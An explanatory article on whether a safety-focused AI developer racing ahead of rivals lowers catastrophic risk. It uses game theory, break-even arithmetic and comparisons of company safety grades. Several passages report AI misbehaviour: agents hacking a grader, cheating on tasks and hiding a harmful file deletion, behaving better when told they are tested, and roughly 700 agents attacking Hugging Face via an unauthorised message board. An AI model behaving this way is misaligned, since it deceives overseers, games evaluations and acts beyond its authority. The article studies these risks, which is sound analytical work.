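# When Racing to Put the More Careful Developer First Reduces Risk

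## What is the argument, and who has made it?

AI companies and governments often defend fast development on grounds of safety. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI systems, and that the world will be safer if the first developer to do so takes the dangers seriously. They conclude that the total risk of catastrophe falls when the more careful developer races, meaning that it develops faster than it otherwise would in order to reach a powerful capability before a rival. But a developer in a hurry has less time to test and correct its systems, so racing can also increase the risk.

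The rivals are frontier developers, the companies (and perhaps one day state projects) that build the most capable AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The catastrophes people fear come mainly from loss of control or from misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Misuse means that people deliberately use a system to cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a small example of loss of control, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable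 swarm could take over the whole internet.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any single developer decides.
2. The rival most likely to get there instead is less careful.
3. The developer that arrives first shapes the outcome for everyone.
4. Racing makes the careful developer more likely to arrive first.
5. Therefore racing lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

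The careful developer is the one whose system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if it came first. The safety gap is the rival's probability of catastrophe minus the careful developer's, before any extra racing. Both depend on facts about systems that mostly do not exist yet, so a developer can sincerely believe it is the careful one and be wrong.

The argument needs all of its premises. If nobody else would build the technology for decades, the careful developer could take its time. If the rival is just as careful, who wins makes no difference to safety. If the rival is reckless but can still release its own dangerous system three months after losing, coming first gains only three months, unless the winner uses them to stop the rival. And if the rival speeds up whenever the careful developer does, the odds of winning stay the same while both developers hurry.

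The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. The premises are about who wins, but the conclusion is about total risk, and racing can make the careful developer's own system more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, an effect called safety erosion. The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that racing reduces risk more by improving the odds of a careful winner than it adds through safety erosion. A break-even condition makes this comparison exact.

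Another problem is that the first premise, that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, becomes truer as more developers act on it, because each one that speeds up brings the date closer for the rest. Amodei concedes a version of this in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### From Google to China

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and about six months later they co-founded OpenAI. The exchange became public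 through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it from the court record.

Altman gave no reason in his email for thinking that Google would be the more dangerous winner, but Musk had one. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as saying that a win for DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". So the original fear was at least partly about who would hold power, which is a separate question from whether Google's engineers would make a fatal mistake.

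In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote to Musk and Altman during a negotiation over the company's structure. They shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) But they also objected that the structure Musk proposed gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either. Within about two years of OpenAI's founding, the people building what was meant to be a safe alternative to Google disagreed about whether their own leaders were safe. This is a reason to be wary of anyone's claim to be the careful party, even one made in good faith, though it does not show that Google would have been the better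 winner.

By 2024 the feared rival in the best-known version of the argument was China. That June Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. One of its chapters, Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, supplies a mechanism for almost every premise:

- **Why arriving first matters.** Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to compress decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technological advantage of the American-led coalition over Iraq in the Gulf War. If AI systems start improving AI very rapidly (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of months might be enough.
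- **Why the rival could win.** China can already make adequate chips, Aschenbrenner argues, and it builds power stations much faster than the United States. Weak security at American labs would also let it steal either the key algorithms or a finished model. If it were then willing to apply less caution, it could go through the intelligence explosion faster and overtake.
- **Why winning by a distance helps safety.** A lead is time that the leader can spend. With two years in hand, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. With two months in hand it would have "no margin at all for safety".

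Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty between the rivals "fanciful", at least while the race is close, because any party could gain an overwhelming advantage by secretly breaking out of it. He argues that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, partly so that China does not resort to last-ditch sabotage.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning does not quite support going as fast as possible. He describes a tight race as the most dangerous situation, and American racing would create one if it provoked the full Chinese effort he predicts and left the two sides nearly even. His most urgent recommendation is to tighten security at the labs. Better security widens a lead by slowing the follower down, without requiring the leader to speed up, so somebody could accept the case for a large lead and still reject racing.

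Aschenbrenner also mixes two reasons for fearing a Chinese victory. One is that China might cut corners on safety. The other, which gets far more space, is that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent and conquer its neighbours, which would be terrible even if the AI worked perfectly. Race models represent this second reason separately as enmity, meaning how bad a developer finds a rival's *safe* victory. Enmity can justify racing even to somebody who expects the race to make an accident more likely. In a critique for Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) thought that the manuscript's assumptions about how soon AGI would arrive needed more scrutiny, which casts some doubt on the first premise as well.

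President Trump has made a brief version of the argument. When reporters in Ireland asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he also suggested that winning would help to address the technology's risks, but did not explain how. He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said they concerned things that "won't happen". Someone who believes this has little need for a safety argument for racing, so the appeal to safety looks secondary.

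Anthropic has used the same reasoning to warn about slowing down. On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute published *When AI builds itself*, on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. They wrote that an effective slowdown would likely be good, but that everyone could be less safe if it merely "lets the least cautious actors catch up". They added that a pause by a single lab would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

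This is an argument against unilateral restraint, meaning one developer slowing down without any promise from the others. It does not imply that the developer should speed up, since a company could accept the whole argument and keep its current speed. In practice, refusing to slow down is hard to distinguish from speeding up, because a frontier developer's ordinary speed is already very high and nobody outside can observe what it would have done without rivals.

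Some critics also doubted Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the post came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported OpenAI's view that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules.

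### Arguments that resemble it

Much of what passes for the racing argument is really something else, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

The most common substitute for this argument is a case for racing for profit or national power. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring that America is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the introduction, the administration wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the introduction with comments by CNAS researchers. The introduction mentions misuse, theft and unforeseen risks as things to prevent or monitor, but it does not say that America should win because a Chinese system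 would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. The case for speed may convince a reader who cares about power or prosperity, but it can't show whether racing lowers risk because it includes no estimate, even a rough one, of the safety gap.

A related argument is that safety research needs to be done at or near the frontier. In the standard statement of it, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that proving a large model dangerous would probably require having one. A safety-minded organisation therefore has to work with models at or near the frontier, but it does not have to be first. Anthropic's early conduct illustrates the difference. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing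 it, and began deployment only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

In the same document, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It also said that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from hastening dangerous deployments, while not falling so far behind that the research lost its value. This position can lead to racing, because the frontier moves, staying near it costs more each year, and a company that needs revenue to keep up will feel the same pressures as its competitors. Still, if access to a rival's strongest model were enough for the research, that would undermine the argument for staying near the frontier without affecting the argument for racing.

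Then there is leading by example, which Anthropic calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a successful careful company leads its rivals to adopt safer practices. Amodei's November 2026 essay describes how this is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can take up. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies, he reports, soon become more interested in the practice. He explicitly denies that the phrase is about "rushing to build safe AI" before others can build the unsafe kind. Leading by example works by making the rivals more careful, that is, by shrinking the safety gap, whereas the racing argument takes the gap as given and tries to change who wins. It can even work from second place, though Amodei thinks it works better from first. (Whether rivals really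 do copy is an empirical question.)

Amodei rejects the racing argument as an account of Anthropic's strategy towards other companies, but he keeps a version of it for China. One reason the same essay gives against stopping or pausing AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Why rivals may race when none of them wants to

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counts Google's leadership among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why such agreement may change nothing.

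In this example, two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. The numbers below are invented and show how much each developer values the result, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Racing on both sides is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone.

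A small change in the payoffs produces an assurance game, or stag hunt. Suppose each developer realises that a hurried victory endangers the winner too, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race only if B races. There are two Nash equilibria, one with both holding back and one with both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

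Writers have described the AI race as different kinds of game. Aschenbrenner describes something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no treaty could contain the temptation to break out. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did so, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. But they also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Both descriptions could be true if developers differ or if secrecy changes how much a developer gains by defecting.

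None of this settles whether racing is right. A developer may race because it does better for itself that way, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it accepts the racing argument and believes the world will be safer if it races. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, and the company itself may not know which one it is acting on.

The risk also depends on time. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a single gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. A more flexible description uses the hazard, which is the rate (per month, for example) at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. With a constant monthly hazard *h*, the probability of a catastrophe within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard of 1% a month therefore gives a probability of about 26% over thirty months.

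Whether Aschenbrenner's six-month stop reduces risk depends on how it changes the later hazard. Suppose the hazard stays at 1% a month during the stop, perhaps because rivals carry on. If the safety work done in that time halves the hazard for the following two years, the total risk over the thirty months falls from about 26% to about 17%. If the work achieves nothing, the total remains about 26%. If a less careful rival uses the six months to overtake and pushes the later hazard up to 2%, the total rises to about 42%.

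## When do the numbers favour racing?

For two developers, a short piece of arithmetic shows when the better odds of a careful winner outweigh the safety lost to racing.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that one developer is careful and its rival is less so, and that exactly one of them builds the decisive system. (If the loser builds its system too, the sum changes, and whether winning prevents that is a separate question.) Six numbers are needed:

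- *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the careful developer's chances of winning without and with racing. *p*₁ is the chance after the rival has responded, so if the rival matches every step, *p*₁ equals *p*₀.
- *c* and *r* are the probabilities that the careful developer and the rival would cause a catastrophe if they won, before any extra racing. The safety gap is *r* − *c*.
- *a* and *b* are the safety erosion, the amounts that the race adds to *c* and to *r*.

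Without racing, the total risk is *p*₀ × *c* + (1 − *p*₀) × *r*. With racing, it is *p*₁ × (*c* + *a*) + (1 − *p*₁) × (*r* + *b*). Subtracting one from the other shows that racing lowers the total risk exactly when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*r* − *c*) > *p*₁ × *a* + (1 − *p*₁) × *b*

The left side is the shift in odds multiplied by the safety gap. The right side is the average erosion, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. This condition is this reference's own accounting, not a theorem from the literature. It does not model how developers behave, so the six numbers must come from elsewhere.

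### A worked example

Suppose a careful developer has a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 30% probability. At its present pace, the careful developer has a 20% chance of winning, and racing would raise that to 60%. These numbers are invented, and the 40-point increase is optimistic.

Without racing, the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%, or 26%. If racing did no harm to safety, it would cut the total by 8 points, to 18%. If the hurry adds 5 points to each developer's risk, making them 15% and 35%, the total is 23%, which is still 3 points lower than without racing. If it adds 10 points to each, the total is 28%, which is 2 points higher than without racing.

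Erosion matters so much because it adds risk whoever wins, while racing helps only when it changes the winner. Out of 100 such races, the careful developer would have won 20 anyway and loses another 40 despite racing. In those 60 cases, racing only makes the winner's system more dangerous. If racing raises the careful developer's chance of winning only from 30% to 40%, it changes the winner in just 10 cases out of 100. The gain is then 2 points, so racing increases risk overall if erosion averages more than 2 points.

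A developer can also increase the total risk while remaining the safer of the two. Suppose only the careful developer cuts corners, and its risk rises from 10% to 25%. It is still safer than its rival, whose risk is 30%, and could truthfully tell the public so. But the total risk is now 27%, compared with 26% if it hadn't raced.

The sum should also include the rival's erosion, *b*, even though the careful developer doesn't control it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. This is a little evidence that *b* is above zero, but a laboratory game is too different from decision-making at an AI company to tell us much about its size.

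### When racing closes the gap

Racing may eliminate the safety gap between the developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. Suppose the two are equally capable, the rival is racing, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels plotted in the paper. By the paper's formulas, a state then has about an 18% chance of winning if it pauses and a 50% chance if it races.

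That is a large shift in odds, but racing also makes the state exactly as dangerous as its rival, so the total risk rises from about 12% to 15%. In this model racing never lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and a state races for the advantages of winning. With a winner-takes-all prize, it would pause against a racing rival only if it considered a catastrophe nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. Against a pausing rival, about 1.6 times would be enough.

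*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) also arrives at equal safety, but in a different way. In its model, several players decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. If competition likewise left two AI developers with equal risks, it would no longer matter for safety which one won. In the worked example, racing would then help only if the risk they shared was below the original 26%.

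Both models treat the loss of safety as something that comes with competing at all, but a developer can also speed up by a small amount. The closest published forerunner of the break-even condition, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, deals with small shifts of resources from safety to capabilities. A developer should make such a shift only if this holds:

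(proportional fall in its chance of a safe system) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportional loss it expects if the rival wins)

In one of the post's cases, a reckless rival will probably win. As the developer moves resources to capabilities, its chance of winning rises steadily to 50%, while its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. A reader corrected the post's original answer for this case in the comments. If the developer doesn't mind a *safe* victory by the rival, it should speed up only until its chance of winning reaches 25%. The rival's degree of recklessness doesn't change this threshold, because a more reckless rival makes winning more valuable but also makes matching its safety level more dangerous, and the two effects cancel.

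Suppose the careful developer carries a 10% risk, its rival carries a 30% risk, and the careful developer has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is then 28%. If the careful developer speeds up until it has a 25% chance, the total falls to about 26.9%. If it keeps going until the race is even, the total rises to 30%, because its own risk has also reached 30%. A limited effort to catch up can therefore reduce the risk even where an all-out race would increase it. These figures assume that the careful developer's risk rises in a straight line with its chance of finishing first. A developer that would lose most of its safety in the first few steps shouldn't take them.

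### Doubt about who is careful

So far the careful developer has known that it is the careful one. Suppose instead that it believes this and is right with probability *q*, and that if it is wrong, the gap is the same size but reversed. The expected gap is then *q* × (*r* − *c*) − (1 − *q*) × (*r* − *c*), or (2*q* − 1) × (*r* − *c*).

At *q* = 70% the multiplier is 0.4, so the gain of 8 points shrinks to 3.2. Five points of erosion, which previously left a net gain of 3, now produce a net loss of 1.8. To break even with that much erosion, the judgement would have to be correct about 81% of the time. At *q* = 50% there is no gain, however large the gap.

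Assuming a complete reversal is harsh. Perhaps a mistaken developer is usually about as safe as its rival, not much worse. In that case the multiplier is simply *q*, the gain at 70% is 5.6 points, and racing still comes out slightly ahead. What matters is the average gap across everything that might turn out to be true. (How anyone could estimate it is a large subject in itself.)

There is a good reason to set *q* below the developer's own confidence. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy a powerful system, and works out what changes if one of them thinks its own safety measures are better. It gains an extra motive to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

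*D* × (π_self − π_rival)

Here *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and each developer's π is the believed chance that its system will be safe. The premium grows with *D*, so among people who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as versions of this reasoning, though Amodei denies that it is Anthropic's strategy towards other companies. Their companies can't all be the safest. If two rivals are each 90% sure of being the careful one, at most one is correct, so no more than half of such beliefs are true. To justify a higher *q*, a developer needs evidence that its rival couldn't cite equally well.

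Tan links the problem to the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take a risky step alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to take it.

If the race reduces both developers' safety by the same amount, the smallest safety gap between them that justifies racing is that reduction divided by the increase in the more careful developer's chance of finishing first. If it is uncertain which developer is more careful, the result is also divided by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability of having identified the right one. The table gives this break-even gap in percentage points.

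| Shift in odds | Erosion of 2 points | Erosion of 5 points | Erosion of 5 points, *q* = 70% | Erosion of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 | 50 | impossible | impossible |
| 20 points | 10 | 25 | 63 | 50 |
| 40 points | 5 | 13 | 31 | 25 |
| 60 points | 3 | 8 | 21 | 17 |

"Impossible" means the gap would have to be 100 points or more. The top row applies when the rival matches most of the extra effort. There, even with 5 points of erosion, the rival would have to be 50 points more dangerous than the careful developer for racing to reduce risk.

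### What the condition leaves out

*a* and *b* include both cut corners, such as skipped tests and overruled warnings, and the loss of preparation time. Racing can bring the decisive system forward for everybody, including university researchers, government testers and legislators who aren't in the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI*. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI, so they will have learned less about safety by the time any given level of capability arrives.

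Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much lengthening a "takeoff period" would reduce risk. The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. On those assumptions, one more month would lower that probability by roughly 2 percentage points.

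A smaller figure is enough to reverse the worked example. If racing brings the winning system forward by four months, and each lost month adds 1 point to the risk whoever wins, the net gain of 3 points becomes a net loss of 1. This assumes that *a* and *b* don't already include the effect of lost time. The amount of time lost also depends on where the careful developer starts. If it is already leading, speeding up brings the date forward by the full amount, but if it starts behind and overtakes at the last moment, the date may hardly change.

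Extra time doesn't always improve safety. Gan distinguishes the danger that builds up each month powerful systems are in use from the danger that comes with each new step in capability. If all the danger were of the first kind and nobody learned anything about safety, going slower would only prolong the exposure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that technical safety research may depend on having the newest models to study. They find it much less plausible that laws, treaties and other social safeguards depend on new models, since these take time regardless of what the models can do.

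The condition also treats all safe victories as equally good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI, disappears once AI systems do what their owners intend. For instance, someone could still use an obedient system to dominate the world. Counting that kind of harm can change the answer for or against racing.

Suppose that a safe victory by the rival would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, an enmity of 0.2, while a safe victory by the careful developer would do no harm. In the example with 10 points of erosion, racing still raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 points, but it lowers the total expected harm, including harm from safe victories, from 37.2 to 32.8 on a scale where a certain catastrophe is 100. Now suppose that the developer with the careful engineers has a domineering leader, so the enmity of 0.2 applies to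 the careful developer's safe victory instead. With only 5 points of erosion, racing lowers the probability of a catastrophe but raises the expected harm from 29.6 to 33.2. OpenAI's founders worried about this sort of winner when they argued over control of the company in 2017.

A race between states could also cause a war before anybody wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American–Chinese race would speed up the automation of warfare and make the balance of power harder to judge. Each side might also fear that the other was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that some analysts, such as the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to protect those weapons even against superintelligence. They reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick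 to attack in a crisis. In the worked example with 5 points of erosion, an added 4% chance of a catastrophic war would cancel the benefit of racing.

With more than two developers, the gain depends on which rival loses winning probability to the careful one. If the example included a third developer with a 12% risk, taking 40 points of winning probability from the rival at 30% would still give a gain of 8 points. Taking them from the developer at 12% would give a gain of only 0.8 points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Even if those grades reflect catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do little for safety by overtaking a company with almost the same grade.

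The erosion of safety may also spread to every developer in the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that adding teams increases the danger under most of the conditions they studied. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a University of Chicago working paper, finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the industry from safety towards speed.

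The same reasoning applies to founding a new, more careful company, as OpenAI's founders did in response to Google. Suppose that two existing developers each have a 30% risk, and that a newcomer with a 10% risk takes a third of the total chance of winning. The total risk falls from 30% to about 23%. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than about 7 percentage points to the risk on average, the total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the newcomer.

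### Compared with what?

The worked example compares racing with continuing at the present pace. Defenders of racing often compare it with losing, while opponents may compare it with a joint slowdown. Suppose that a joint slowdown would leave the odds unchanged and halve both developers' risks, to 5% and 15%. The effect of the same race on risk then depends heavily on which alternative it is compared with.

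| Alternative to racing | Total risk under the alternative | Racing with 5 points of erosion (23%) | Racing with 10 points of erosion (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain defeat | 30% | 7 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Present pace | 26% | 3 points lower | 2 points higher |
| Joint slowdown | 13% | 10 points higher | 15 points higher |

Using certain defeat as the baseline overstates the benefit of racing, because the developer already had a 20% chance of winning without it. With 10 points of erosion, this makes a harmful race look useful. Even with no erosion, racing would leave a risk of 18%, well above the 13% under a joint slowdown.

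Published guesses often suggest that slowing down would cut the risk by more than half. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes scenarios with different amounts of political will and time for safety work. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, he tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in something like today's world and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that includes a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which the risk falls from 75% at full speed to around 40% if the American government caps the risk that companies may take, while the United States stays ahead of China. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 4.1% when all developers follow a common rule that stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

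None of these figures was measured. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative, so Gan's paper isn't independent support for that figure. Still, the reduction in risk from changing who wins can't exceed the increase in the more careful developer's odds of winning multiplied by the safety gap between the developers. If slowing down together is even half as effective as Gan and the AI Futures Project assume, few races could reduce risk as much.

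A single company can't choose a joint slowdown, though. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), pacing and racing can each be an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. The fair baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A company acting alone has to compare racing with its present pace or with unilateral restraint, while governments that could negotiate a limit also have to compare racing with that limit.

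Racing may also prevent an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races, so it shouldn't treat the opponent's racing as certain. In the example with 5 points of erosion, suppose a joint slowdown is possible only if the careful developer keeps its present pace. Racing leaves a risk of 23%. Waiting leaves 13% if the agreement succeeds and 26% if it fails, so waiting is safer whenever the agreement has more than about a 23% chance of success.

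## How large is the safety gap between rivals, and who can judge it?

Nobody can measure the safety gap directly, because it concerns systems that the rivals haven't built yet. Outsiders can compare how companies organise their safety work, how current models behave in tests, and what has already gone wrong. Developers differ a lot on each measure, but their ranking changes from one measure to another, and inferring a difference in the probability of catastrophe from any of them requires strong assumptions.

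### Grades for companies

The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in six domains. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the domains.

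| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

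Existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes in the racing argument, covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in this domain, and Google DeepMind is one step behind. Much of Anthropic's lead in the overall score comes from domains such as information sharing, which has the same weight as existential safety and includes whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbots. So the index is evidence of a gap between the top three companies and most of the others, but it provides little evidence of a gap among the top three on the risks that matter most here.

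Some of the measured difference reflects how open companies are. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The graders also consider whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Rejecting such a ban doesn't by itself make a company more likely to have an accident. The index also doesn't assess how much each company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. This is a serious omission, since a thief could give a careful developer's model to a careless rival.

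Published safety frameworks are weaker evidence than they appear. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, and the other four companies have not. According to the graders, the frameworks rarely state their thresholds in numbers. OpenAI's leaders can override their own Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no defined authority that would have to act when a model crosses a threshold. Several companies have also weakened their frameworks over time. The public can still criticize a company for breaking a framework that its leaders can override, but such a framework gives little assurance about what they will decide in the last weeks of a close race.

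### Tests of models

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to disclose. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

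Rival developers' models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's two best-placed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

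But Google also has Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6%. The range among Google's models is wider than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single rate for Google, and even less to project that rate onto the much more powerful system that would decide a race.

Safeguards against misuse differ too. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably defeating them varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For misuse, though, the widely available model with the weakest safeguards may matter more than the winner's model, because that is the one a criminal would choose.

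Another problem with the tests is that models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

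This was a few days' work, which the author calls very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. If the effect is general, however, tests will make the models that are best at recognising them look safer than they are, and those are likely to be the leaders' models. Different tests also give conflicting comparisons of the same models. On another benchmark, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, while Gray Swan found the two about equal.

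### Incidents

Incidents outside the laboratory don't depend on a tester's scenario. The most serious one so far became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had reached its systems. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Amodei cited this swarm of agents when he called for a slowdown.

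The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, whereas earlier accounts had assumed one or two. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, looking for a way past a test of hacking skill.

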